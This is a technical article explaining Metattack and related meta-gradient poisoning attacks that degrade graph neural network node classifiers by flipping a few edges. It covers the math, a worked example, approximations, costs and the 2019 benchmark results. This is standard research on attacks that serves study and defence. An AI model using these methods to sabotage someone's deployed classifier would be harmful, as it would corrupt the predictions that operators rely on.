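# Poisoning graph neural networks by changing edges: Metattack and later bilevel attacks on node classification

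## Node classification on graphs and how a graph can be poisoned

Metattack is a method for lowering the accuracy of a graph neural network by adding or removing a small number of edges in the graph before the network trains on it. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) introduced it in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. They attacked node classification, the task of predicting the classes of the nodes in a single graph when only a few are known.

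The usual example is a citation network, where each node is a paper, an edge joins two papers if one cites the other, and the class is the paper's topic. People label a few papers by hand, and a model predicts the topics of the rest. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for each of the $N$ nodes, with $a_{uv}=1$ if an edge joins $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. It is symmetric because researchers normally ignore which paper cited the other. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, which for a paper records the words that occur in it. Labels are scarce. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on the citation network Cora using the topics of 140 of its 2,708 papers, twenty for each of seven topics.

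### The graph convolutional network

Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, is the one that most of the attacks below set out to damage. With two layers it computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\hat A X W^{(0)}\big)W^{(1)}\Big), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees (numbers of edges), counting that extra edge, so the entry of $\hat A$ for linked nodes $u$ and $v$ is $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$. Multiplying $X$ by $\hat A$ replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' features. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns each node's row into probabilities over the classes. Training adjusts the weight matrices $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ to minimise the cross-entropy,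 which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, summed over the labelled nodes only.

Averaging over neighbours helps because of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a class. For example, papers on neural networks mostly cite other papers on neural networks. If an abstract contains few words that indicate its class, the words of neighbouring papers make up for that. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) notes that averaging also mixes the features of unlabelled nodes with those of nearby labelled nodes. The gain was large on Cora, where Kipf and Welling's GCN reached 81.5% accuracy, against 55.1% for a network that used the words and ignored the edges. It was much smaller on PubMed, a network of medical papers, at 79.0% against 71.4%.

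An attacker exploits the same averaging. In a part of the graph where every paper has two links, each paper draws a third of its averaged features from itself and a third from each neighbour. If the attacker adds a false link between two such papers on different topics, each enters the other's average with a weight of a quarter. The second layer averages again, so the false link also changes the output for the neighbours of both papers. It has a smaller effect on nodes two steps away, because it changes both papers' degrees and therefore the weights on their existing edges.

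This assumes that $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are fixed. If the model trains on the altered graph, the edge can also change these weights. All nodes share them, so a local change can affect predictions anywhere in the graph.

### Why the threat is at training time

A node classifier usually trains on the same graph that an attacker has altered, because the learning is transductive, meaning that the unlabelled test nodes are present during training with their features and edges, and only their labels are missing. An image classifier, by contrast, is ordinarily trained on one set of pictures and then applied to new ones. In a citation network, the papers that need a topic are in the graph from the start, so adding a false edge to one of them changes the training data.

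Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) concluded in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that attacks on a model with static weights, the subject of most research on adversarial examples at the time, are not realistic here. The attacker must account for the model being retrained on the manipulated graph. The argument holds only if the operator retrains after the change. An operator who trains once and keeps using the same weights as the graph grows still faces attacks on static weights, and some of the work described below assumes this setup.

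### Kinds of attack

A poisoning attack changes the data before training, while an evasion attack changes the input of a model that is already trained and stays fixed. The formulas differ only in which graph the weights are trained on, which is the perturbed graph for poisoning and the clean graph for evasion.

Attacks also differ in aim. A targeted attack is meant to make the model misclassify one chosen node or a small set of nodes, while a global attack is meant to lower accuracy over all test nodes. Much of the literature calls global attacks "untargeted", a term that causes some confusion. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, describe their attack as non-targeted although it goes after one node at a time. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, list the same attack as targeted.

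As for what the attacker knows, Jin and colleagues distinguish three settings:

- White-box: the attacker has everything, including the trained weights of the victim model.
- Grey-box: the attacker sees the graph, the features and the training labels, but not the victim model.
- Black-box: the attacker has neither the weights nor the training labels, but still sees the graph and the features and can query the model for its outputs.

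Metattack works in the grey-box setting, where the attacker trains a surrogate model in place of the unknown victim, chooses edge changes that hurt the surrogate, and relies on those changes also hurting the victim. A real attacker might not be able to see as much of the data as this setting assumes. The categories are only approximate. For example, *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the data and model, but the survey's table lists its method as black-box, presumably because the method needs no labels.

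Every attack also needs a limit, because success would show little if the attacker could rewrite the whole graph. The main limit is the budget, the largest number of edges the attacker may add or remove, usually a percentage of the edges in the clean graph. Zügner and colleagues thought a budget alone was too weak and added a test on the degree distribution, because two networks with very different degrees are easy to tell apart. Their procedure fits a power law to the degrees before and after the change and compares the fits with a likelihood-ratio statistic. It rejects any edge change that would push the statistic above roughly 0.004. This cut-off is strict, since two degree sequences drawn from the same power law would fail it 95% of the time. Metattack uses the same test.

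### The benchmark graphs

Four graphs recur throughout this literature. Zügner and Günnemann give these sizes, counting only the largest connected component of each:

| Graph | Content | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | papers and citations | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 |
| Citeseer | papers and citations | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PolBlogs | political blogs and links | 1,222 | 16,714 | none | 2 |
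| PubMed | papers and citations | 19,717 | 44,324 | 500 | 3 |

The graphs are small, and three of them are sparse. A node has 3.6 neighbours on average in Citeseer, 4.5 in PubMed and 5.7 in Cora-ML, so a single false edge is a sizeable part of what the GCN averages. PolBlogs is denser, with about 27 neighbours per node, and has no node features. On Cora-ML, a 5% budget lets the attacker change 399 edges, chosen from about 3.9 million pairs of nodes.

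Kipf and Welling's Cora is a different version from Cora-ML, and their Citeseer has 3,327 nodes while the one in the attack papers has 2,110, so accuracies on their datasets are not comparable with those in the attack papers. Bojchevski and Günnemann list 15,962 edges for Cora-ML, double the figure above, because they count each edge once in each direction.

Papers report either accuracy, the percentage of test nodes that the model classifies correctly, or the misclassification rate, the percentage it gets wrong. The figures below are accuracies, except those from tables of misclassification rates.

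### Attacks before Metattack

The first attacks on graph neural networks appeared in 2018 and targeted single nodes. Dai and colleagues studied what an attacker could do to a trained GCN by deleting one edge within two steps of the target node. Their main method, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning to pick the two ends of an edge one after the other, so it does not have to score every pair. It receives a reward of 1 if the GCN then misclassifies the target and −1 otherwise. It needs only the GCN's predicted labels.

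On Cora, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 71.2%. Trying every permitted deletion would have lowered it only slightly further, to 70.7%, while random deletions lowered it only to 78.5%. Each test node was evaluated with its own deletion from an otherwise clean graph, so the 71.2% is not the accuracy on any single altered graph. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, which makes this an evasion attack.

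Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann's method, Nettack, handles poisoning, also one target node at a time. In principle the attacker would have to retrain the model for every candidate change to see what it does. Nettack avoids this with a simplified surrogate. Dropping the ReLU from the GCN lets the two weight matrices merge into one, which leaves

$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A^2 X W\big).$$

The attacker trains $W$ once, on the clean graph, and then keeps it fixed. For each permitted edge change, Nettack computes how much the change would raise the score of the highest-scoring wrong class relative to that of the target's original class. It makes the best change, updates the graph and repeats until the budget runs out. It can alter features in the same way. With $W$ fixed, an edge change affects the target's scores only through the target's row of $\hat A^2$, and Nettack uses a formula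 that updates each entry of that row in constant time. A real GCN is trained on the altered graph only after the attack is finished.

The main test used 40 target nodes per random split, all of which the surrogate had classified correctly. For each target, the attacker could make as many changes as the target had edges, plus two. On Cora-ML, the share of targets that the retrained GCN classified correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.01. When the attacker could alter only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, the share fell to 0.67. Given a generous budget, then, a surrogate that ignores retraining was good enough to ruin predictions for single nodes. The gradient of the loss for an edge, however, often disagreed with the true change in loss from flipping it, sometimes even in sign, because a gradient describes an infinitesimal change, while flipping an edge adds or removes it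 entirely. This is a problem for any attack that ranks edges by gradient, including Metattack.

Bojchevski and Günnemann studied damage to a graph as a whole, but for a different kind of model. DeepWalk uses random walks on the graph to learn a vector for each node without labels, and a separate classifier can use the vectors later. Gradients cannot pass through the random walks, so they used an earlier result that DeepWalk is equivalent to factorising a certain matrix. Its loss after optimal training can be calculated directly from that matrix's smaller singular values. The attack therefore doesn't need to train the model, only to estimate how each edge flip changes the eigenvalues that determine those singular values. On Cora-ML, the resulting loss estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss, compared with 0.11 for a simpler gradient method.

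Adding 6% more edges to PolBlogs cut classification performance by more than 23%, but the damage carried over only weakly to GCNs. Removing 250 edges from Cora-ML lowered a GCN's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) by 3.3%, and removing 500 lowered it by 2.3%, which looks more like noise than a trend. Another 2018 paper, *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, poisoned DeepWalk and a related method, LINE, to degrade link prediction.

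The remaining technique came from outside graph research. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Wongrassamee and colleagues (2017) computed how the training data should change by differentiating through the training procedure, which they ran in reverse to save computing resources. They presented the method as applicable to neural networks, but Zügner and Günnemann concluded from the results that it worked on simple linear classifiers and had little success against deep networks. The method also treated data points as independent of one another, which the nodes of a graph are not.

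By the end of 2018, nobody had published a poisoning attack on the overall accuracy of a node classifier that learns from labels. The survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) also credits Zügner and Günnemann with the first study of non-targeted attacks. Running Nettack on every node in turn would not have been a practical substitute, because its published budget would allow a total of 21,582 changes to Cora-ML, a graph with 7,981 edges. A global attack has to find a few hundred edges to change that do harm far beyond their own neighbourhoods, and the obvious way to do this is to alter the weights the classifier learns. Zügner and Günnemann therefore stopped using a fixed surrogate and made the attacker's objective depend on the outcome of training on the altered graph.

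## How the meta-gradient attack works

Zügner and Günnemann write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

$$\min_{\hat A\in\Phi(A)}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat A)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat A)\big).$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training. It finds the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise $\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$, the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes of the attacker's graph $\hat A$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses $\hat A$ from $\Phi(A)$, the set of allowed graphs. These differ from the clean graph in at most $\Delta$ edges (the budget), give every node at least one neighbour, and pass the test on the degree distribution. The attack loss $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the trained model does badly. The features stay constant, so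 the formula leaves them out.

A problem of this form is called bilevel because the outer objective depends on the solution of the inner problem. Later papers have kept this formulation. For example, *GPromptShield* (2026), a paper on making prompt tuning of graph models robust, introduces Metattack as the classic grey-box poisoning attack and states it as a bilevel problem.

The inner problem requires a lot of computation because evaluating even one candidate graph takes a whole training run. On Cora-ML, an attacker would have to train about 3.9 million models to learn the effect of every possible first change. Choosing all 399 changes of a 5% budget this way, one at a time, would take about 1.6 billion training runs.

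The outer problem is difficult because edges are discrete. Two nodes either have an edge or they don't, so an attacker can't change an edge slightly and check whether the loss went up, as they could with a pixel's brightness. The attacker instead has to choose which $\Delta$ entries of the $N \times N$ adjacency matrix to change. Ignoring symmetry, there are $\binom{N^2}{\Delta}$ ways to do this, a number that grows as $N^{2\Delta}$. Even if each pair of nodes is counted only once, the number of ways to choose 399 changes on Cora-ML has more than 1,700 digits.

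To get around both difficulties, Zügner and Günnemann borrowed a technique for tuning hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that are chosen before training. If every training step is differentiable, one can compute how a small change in a hyperparameter would affect the loss after training. They treated the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and tuned it to make the model worse.

### Two losses for the attacker

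The attacker wants to raise the loss on the test nodes but doesn't have the labels needed to compute it. Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes for that loss.

Meta-Train sets $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}=-\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$, the negative of the training loss on the labelled nodes. The argument is that a model with a high error on its training nodes will very likely do badly on other nodes too. But an overfitted model can have a low training loss and still generalise poorly, so Meta-Train can miss changes that hurt only the test nodes.

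In Meta-Self, the attacker trains a surrogate on the clean graph and uses its predicted class for each unlabelled node as a pseudo-label. The attack loss is $-\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$, where $\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$ is the cross-entropy on the unlabelled nodes, computed with the pseudo-labels. A GCN trained on the clean Cora-ML graph misclassifies about one unlabelled node in six, and the surrogate presumably makes a similar number of mistakes. Where a pseudo-label is wrong, raising $\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$ pushes the model away from a wrong answer and might even correct it.

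The attack uses the pseudo-labels only to measure the damage. In both variants, the surrogate trains on the true labels of the labelled nodes, as the victim model will.

### Differentiating through training

Take one entry $a$ of the adjacency matrix and let it have fractional values for the moment. Write $\mathcal L$ for the loss the attacker wants to raise, either $\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$ or $\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$. With plain gradient descent and learning rate $\alpha$, each training step is

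$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,a).$$

After $T$ steps the loss is $\mathcal L(\theta_T,a)$. It depends on $a$ in two places, because the model uses the edge when it makes predictions and the weights $\theta_T$ came from training on a graph that contained the edge. The chain rule gives one term for each:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{da}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial a}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{da}}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

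The meta-gradient is this total derivative, taken for every pair of nodes. The direct term measures how changing an edge affects the predictions when the weights are fixed, and the indirect term measures how the change affects them through the weights the model learns.

To calculate $d\theta_T/da$, differentiate the training step:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{da}=(I-\alpha H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{da}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,a),$$

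where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights at step $t$. The initial weights are random and don't depend on the graph, so $d\theta_0/da=0$. Applying the formula $T$ times, which is what "unrolling" means, gives

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{da}=-\alpha\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(I-\alpha H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\alpha H_{t+1})\,\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,a).$$

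At each training step, the edge slightly changes the gradient used to update the weights. The product of matrices carries that change through the remaining steps, and the sum adds up the contributions from all steps.

Doing this forwards for each of the $N^2$ entries would be slow, so the attacker works backwards, starting from $g_T=\partial\mathcal L/\partial\theta_T$ and computing $g_t=(I-\alpha H_t)\,g_{t+1}$ back to the first step. Each step contributes $-\alpha\,g_{t+1}\cdot\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,a)$ to the derivative for the entry $a$. A single backward pass therefore gives the derivative for every pair of nodes, including pairs with no edge between them, but it requires the weights from all the steps. Zügner and Günnemann's released code uses TensorFlow, a library that computes such derivatives automatically. In their experiments,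 the surrogate trained for 100 steps of gradient descent with momentum. Momentum adds a term to the recursion, but the method works the same way.

In Meta-Train, the indirect term is a product that includes the derivative of the training loss with respect to the weights. This derivative is zero at an exact minimum of the training loss, so the indirect term is nonzero only because the surrogate stops training before reaching one. Meta-Self doesn't depend on stopping early, because weights that minimise the loss on the labelled nodes generally don't minimise it on the unlabelled ones.

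The main reason to stop the simulated training early is to save computation. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) uses the same technique for the opposite purpose, to construct a substitute graph on which a GNN trains about as well as on the original. It also trains for only a few steps because training to convergence would take too much computation. Simulating training more accurately, with more steps, didn't always produce a more harmful graph. Zügner and Günnemann also ran Meta-Self with 10 steps instead of 100, changing 5% of the edges. The GCN's misclassification rate was lower with 10 steps on Citeseer (29.9% against 34.6%) and PolBlogs (17.4% against 22.5%), but higher on Cora-ML (29.7% against 24.5%).

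In *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) tested how much the indirect term contributes. They trained the surrogate once and then held its weights fixed, which leaves only the direct term. On Citeseer, this version lowered accuracy less than the full attack did. They also found that the direct term was about the same size for all pairs of nodes, while the indirect term was much larger for pairs that included a labelled node.

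The training loss $\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$ is a sum over labelled nodes only. In a two-layer GCN, an edge whose ends are both more than two steps from every labelled node therefore has no influence on $\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$, so the indirect term of its meta-gradient is exactly zero.

### One edge at a time

The usual next move would be to subtract a multiple of the gradient from the adjacency matrix. That would turn a sparse matrix of zeros and ones into a dense matrix of fractions, which no longer describes a graph and takes far more memory. Zügner and Günnemann therefore use fractional edges only to compute the gradient, and the changes themselves are whole edges. Their surrogate is the linearised two-layer GCN from Nettack. With Meta-Self, their Algorithm 1 runs as follows:

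1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and use its predictions as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled nodes.
2. Draw new random weights and train the surrogate for $T$ steps on the current graph, using only the known labels.
3. Compute $\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$ and backpropagate it through all $T$ steps to get the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
4. Multiply the meta-gradient of each pair $(u,v)$ by $1-2a_{uv}$ to get its score.
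5. Flip the pair with the highest score among those the constraints allow, adding the edge if it is absent and deleting it if it is present.
6. Go back to step 2 and repeat until the budget is spent.

The factor in step 4 is 1 for a pair without an edge and −1 for a pair with one. An attacker can only increase $a_{uv}$ from 0 or decrease it from 1, so a negative gradient on an existing edge means deleting that edge should raise the loss. Multiplying by −1 gives the deletion a positive score, so the attacker can compare deletions and insertions on the same scale.

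The method is greedy, picking each edge as if it were the last and never reconsidering a combination of changes. But the attack retrains the surrogate after every flip, so each score reflects the earlier changes. The pseudo-labels from step 1 stay the same throughout.

Anyone implementing the attack from the paper should note that the text and Algorithm 1 give the meta-gradient opposite signs. The text minimises $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$, the *negative* of the loss, and defines the meta-gradient as the gradient of $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$. It then picks the pair with the largest score, which, read literally, would be the edge that helps the model most. Algorithm 1 instead takes the gradient of $\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$ itself, so the largest score belongs to the edge that should do the most harm. The conference poster by Zügner and Günnemann avoids the confusion by maximising the test loss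 in the outer problem. The derivation above and the example below follow the same convention, so a positive gradient means that the loss rises as $a$ increases.

### A worked example

A model with a single weight is enough to show what the meta-gradient captures and where it goes wrong. A labelled node has feature 1 and label 1, and the attacker is considering a false edge from it to a node with feature −1. Let $a$ be the weight of that edge. The model averages the labelled node's feature with its neighbour's, which gives

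$$x=\frac{1-a}{1+a},$$

and predicts $wx$. The loss is half the squared error. Training consists of one step of size 0.5 from $w=0$. The gradient of $\tfrac12(wx-1)^2$ at $w=0$ is $-x$, so the learned weight is $w=0.5x$. There is also a test node with feature 1, label 1 and no neighbours. Its prediction is simply $w$, so its loss is

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12(0.5x-1)^2.$$

Without the edge, $a=0$, $x=1$ and $w=0.5$, and the test loss is 0.125.

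The false edge doesn't touch the test node, so if $w$ stays at 0.5, the test loss doesn't depend on $a$ and the direct term is 0. For the indirect term, $dx/da=-2/(1+a)^2$, which is −2 at $a=0$, and therefore $dw/da=-1$. The derivative of the test loss with respect to the weight is $w-1=-0.5$. Multiplying this by $dw/da$ gives a meta-gradient of +0.5.

Adding the edge sets $a=1$, so the two features cancel, $x=0$, and the training step leaves the weight at 0. The test loss rises to 0.5, an increase of 0.375. An attacker who held the weights fixed would have given this edge a score of 0, even though it quadruples the loss on a node it isn't connected to. The edge raises the loss only by changing the learned weight, and only the indirect term measures that effect.

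The meta-gradient has the right sign but overestimates the damage by a third. It is the slope of the loss at $a=0$, and using it as a score assumes the slope stays constant up to $a=1$, when it actually falls from 0.5 to 0.25. For deletion, the score underestimates the change in loss. Once the edge is in the graph, its score is $-1\times0.25=-0.25$, but deleting it would lower the loss by 0.375.

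The attacker only needs to rank edges, so the overestimate matters because it differs between them. Suppose the labelled node already had one neighbour with feature 1. The averaged feature would then be $(2-a)/(2+a)$, the meta-gradient would be 0.25, and adding the edge would raise the loss by 0.22. The overestimate falls to an eighth because one more neighbour changes the average less. In this example, the approximation is therefore worst for nodes with few neighbours, which are common in Cora-ML and Citeseer.

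### How unreliable the scores are

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) examined this error on real graphs in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*. They plotted the gradient for several edges as $a$ moved from 0 to 1, and the curves were smooth but far from flat. The usual method overestimated the effect of the change in three of the four plotted examples and underestimated it in the fourth.

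Liu and colleagues address this by averaging the gradient at five points, $a=0.2$, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In the worked example, the average would be 0.35, close to the true 0.375, if the attacker repeated the training step at each point. They skip this retraining to save time, so their average does not account for how the learned weights would change as the edge is added.

They tested the correction by removing it from their attack. The retrained GCN's accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points on the four graphs they used, so the attack was slightly weaker without the correction. This test may understate the effect of the error, because they correct only the 64 pairs with the highest uncorrected gradients and miss any edge whose gradient is underestimated so badly that it falls outside those 64.

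Random initial weights are another source of error. Liu and colleagues retrained the surrogate 500 times on the same graph and recorded the gradients of two edges. The gradients averaged about 0.004 and 0.007, and attacking the second edge did more damage. But they varied so much that a single run could rank the first edge higher. Algorithm 1 uses a single run for each flip. Averaging over several runs would multiply the computation, so Liu and colleagues instead add 0.8 times the previous iteration's accumulated gradient to each new one. Without this step, GCN accuracy after the attack was 0.3 to 1.5 points higher. The smallest of these differences is no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

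Metattack still worked despite these problems, and a greedy attack can tolerate many ranking errors as long as each edge it picks does some harm. But those edges are not the most harmful ones, so a model that keeps its accuracy under Metattack could still fail under a better search.

### Cheaper approximations

Zügner and Günnemann also tried to avoid differentiating through training. One option is the first-order approximation, which Finn and colleagues had proposed in 2017 for few-shot learning, the problem of adapting a model to a new task from a handful of examples. It treats the trained weights as constants that don't depend on the graph:

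$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}}\approx\nabla_A\mathcal L\big(f_{\tilde\theta_T}(A)\big),$$

where the tilde marks weights through which no gradient passes. This is much more damaging to the method here than in few-shot learning. There, the outer variable is the initial weights, and the approximation passes the final gradient straight back to them. Here the outer variable is the graph, and only the direct term is left. In the worked example the result is 0. The first-order attack was also among the weakest in the 2019 experiments.

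*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) describes a later attack, Meta-PGD, which gradually changes a relaxed adjacency matrix instead of flipping one edge at a time. It computes the meta-gradient by unrolling training, as Metattack does. As with Metattack, the meta-gradient can be replaced with the gradient at fixed trained weights, and the resulting attack is called PGD.

The other approximation, called A-Meta, adds up the direct gradients at every step of training:

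$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}}\approx\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\lambda\,\nabla_A\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\tilde\theta_t}(A)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\nabla_A\mathcal L_{\text{self}}\big(f_{\tilde\theta_t}(A)\big)\Big].$$

The approximation uses only the labelled nodes when $\lambda=1$ (A-Meta-Train), only the unlabelled nodes when $\lambda=0$ (A-Meta-Self), and both when $\lambda=0.5$ (A-Meta-Both). Algorithm 2 in the paper replaces the true meta-gradient in Algorithm 1 with this sum, plus one extra term for the initial weights. It needs no second derivatives, and the attacker can discard each set of weights after adding its gradient to the sum.

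The idea comes from a heuristic by Nichol and Schulman for finding good initial weights. Zügner and Günnemann acknowledge that it is not directly connected to the meta-gradient formula. Their intuition is that the sum points in the direction in which the loss rose most, on average, during training.

The worked example suggests why it can succeed anyway. A-Meta-Self gives the false edge a score of 0 because the edge doesn't change the test node's prediction at any step. A-Meta-Train uses the labelled node instead. With the initial weight of 0 the gradient is 0, but with the learned weight of 0.5 it is $(0.5-1)\times0.5\times(-2)=0.5$. The sum is 0.5, which happens to equal the meta-gradient. An edge that worsens the prediction for a labelled node tends to worsen training too, so the direct effect on labelled nodes can serve as a proxy for the indirect effect on other nodes. The proxy is imperfect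 because the sum contains no information about which unlabelled nodes the altered weights will hurt.

In their first comparison, Zügner and Günnemann found that A-Meta-Self was weaker than A-Meta-Both on Cora-ML and Citeseer, and they left A-Meta-Self out of the main tests.

### Time and memory

The attacker can add or remove an edge between any two nodes, so the attack needs a gradient for all $N^2$ entries of the adjacency matrix. The backward pass only needs the products of the matrices $H_t$ with a vector, so it never has to build the matrices in full. Zügner and Günnemann put the time at $O(N^2)$ per training step, or $O(TN^2)$ for one meta-gradient. The attack computes a new meta-gradient for each of its $\Delta$ flips, so the total is $O(\Delta TN^2)$. With 100 training steps per meta-gradient and 399 flips, a 5% attack on Cora-ML takes 39,900 training steps.

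Yoon and colleagues give a lower figure, $O((N+m)T)$ for a graph with $m$ edges. This covers passing features along the existing edges but appears to leave out the gradients for absent edges, which the attack needs to score insertions.

Memory is the tighter limit. The attack needs $O(N^2+T|\theta|)$ memory, where $|\theta|$ is the number of weights, because it stores the matrix of scores and the weights from each of the $T$ training steps. The A-Meta variants need only $O(N^2)$ and take about as long to run. In theory, the difference looks modest for Cora-ML, where the surrogate has 20,153 weights. Storing them for 100 steps takes about 2 million numbers, compared with 7.9 million entries in the adjacency matrix.

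Actual memory use is much higher than these counts suggest. Yoon and colleagues measured 5.5 GB for Metattack on a version of Cora with 2,485 nodes, whose full adjacency matrix takes about 25 MB in 32-bit numbers. Presumably the software keeps large intermediate results from every training step for the backward pass.

In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann estimated that their attacks could handle graphs of roughly 20,000 nodes on a commodity GPU. PubMed was the only graph of about that size in their experiments, and they attacked it using A-Meta-Self with 30 training steps. The estimate looks optimistic for the full meta-gradient, which would need around 350 GB on PubMed if the 5.5 GB grew in proportion to $N^2$. Even with a 48 GB GPU, Yoon and colleagues cut their larger graphs into pieces of at most 3,000 nodes, attacked each piece separately and put the changed edges back into the whole graph.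 This makes the attack feasible, but it can't add false edges between nodes in different pieces. Zügner and Günnemann had suggested computing gradients only for a promising subset of node pairs, but left that to future work.

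## What the 2019 experiments measured

Zügner and Günnemann ran most of their tests on the three smaller graphs, Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs. The attacker and the models had labels for 10% of the nodes (281 papers in Cora-ML), and the other 90% served as the test set. Each attack ran on five splits into labelled and unlabelled nodes, and each victim model trained ten times on each of the five poisoned graphs, so each misclassification rate is an average over 50 training runs. By default, the surrogate trained for 100 steps before each flip.

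The victim model always trained on the same labelled nodes the attacker had used to plan the attack. This favours the attacker, because the meta-gradient depends heavily on which nodes have labels. The model might lose less accuracy if its operator labelled a different 10% of the nodes after the attack, but the experiments didn't cover that case.

There were three victims:

- The GCN, which is the closest to the attacker's surrogate.
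- The Column Network (CLN), another graph neural network that passes information between neighbours.
- Logistic regression on DeepWalk embeddings. DeepWalk uses no labels or node features, so an attack planned on a linearised GCN has the furthest to transfer here.

The published figures have 95% confidence intervals for the mean, mostly between ±0.3 and ±1 point on the citation graphs, which look too narrow. Two of the paper's tables list different GCN misclassification rates for the attack A-Meta-Both at 5% of edges on Cora-ML, 22.5 ± 0.6 in one and 20.7 ± 0.4 in the other. The intervals may be too narrow partly because the ten trainings on each split share a poisoned graph, so 50 trainings contain only five independent attacks. A gap of a point or two between attacks is weak evidence that one is better. The main tests left out A-Meta-Self as the weaker approximation, though it had trailed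 A-Meta-Both by only 0.7 points on Cora-ML and 0.3 on Citeseer.

### The attacks used for comparison

Almost any change that links nodes of different classes will hurt a GCN somewhat, so the meta-gradient attack should be compared with a cruder one. The main baseline is DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"). *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a way for a group of people to hide from software that searches for communities. Such software typically looks for a division of the network with high modularity, a score that is higher when links are dense within communities and sparse between them. DICE therefore has some members of the group "unfriend" each other and others befriend outsiders.

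Zügner and Günnemann applied the idea of DICE to classes. For each change, their version randomly chooses whether to add or remove an edge. It removes edges only between nodes of the same class and adds them only between nodes of different classes. This requires the true labels of all nodes, including the test nodes. DICE therefore uses more information than Metattack, but it does not search for the most harmful edges.

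DICE remains a common baseline. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses it for its original purpose, with a parameter that sets the share of the budget spent on deletions. The 2019 version left that share to chance, while about 80% of Meta-Self's changes on Cora-ML were additions. Part of Meta-Self's lead over DICE could come from a better mix of additions and deletions, and a version of DICE that mostly added edges would have been a closer comparison.

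The other comparison attacks were:

- The first-order approximation, which treats the trained weights as constants.
- Nettack, adapted to a global attack. For every single change, it picks a random unlabelled node and makes the change that most hurts that node.
- Metattack with the true test labels in place of pseudo-labels, which the paper calls "Meta w/ Oracle". No real attacker could run it.

All attacks had to pass the test on the degree distribution. Dropping that test made little difference to the damage Meta-Self did to a GCN on Citeseer.

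### Damage to the GCN

The table gives the GCN's misclassification rate in per cent after changes to 1%, 5% and 10% of the edges, in that order.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean graph) | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 16.6 / 18.0 / 19.5 | 28.4 / 28.9 / 29.7 | 7.7 / 11.2 / 14.4 |
| First-order | 16.6 / 17.2 / 17.6 | 28.2 / 28.3 / 28.2 | 7.0 / 7.8 / 7.7 |
| Nettack, random targets | – | 29.0 / 31.9 / – | – |
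| A-Meta-Train | 16.3 / 21.8 / 28.1 | 29.1 / 31.9 / 34.3 | 8.9 / 11.9 / 12.8 |
| A-Meta-Both | 17.4 / 20.7 / 24.6 | 28.5 / 28.6 / 29.1 | 13.7 / 19.8 / 22.7 |
| Meta-Train | 16.2 / 22.0 / 37.3 | 28.3 / 30.3 / 31.8 | 9.4 / 16.3 / 28.7 |
| Meta-Self | 17.0 / 24.5 / 34.5 | 29.2 / 34.6 / 38.6 | 11.4 / 22.5 / 26.1 |
| True test labels | 16.2 / 21.0 / 34.8 | 30.1 / 34.2 / 40.1 | 13.6 / 25.6 / 28.9 |

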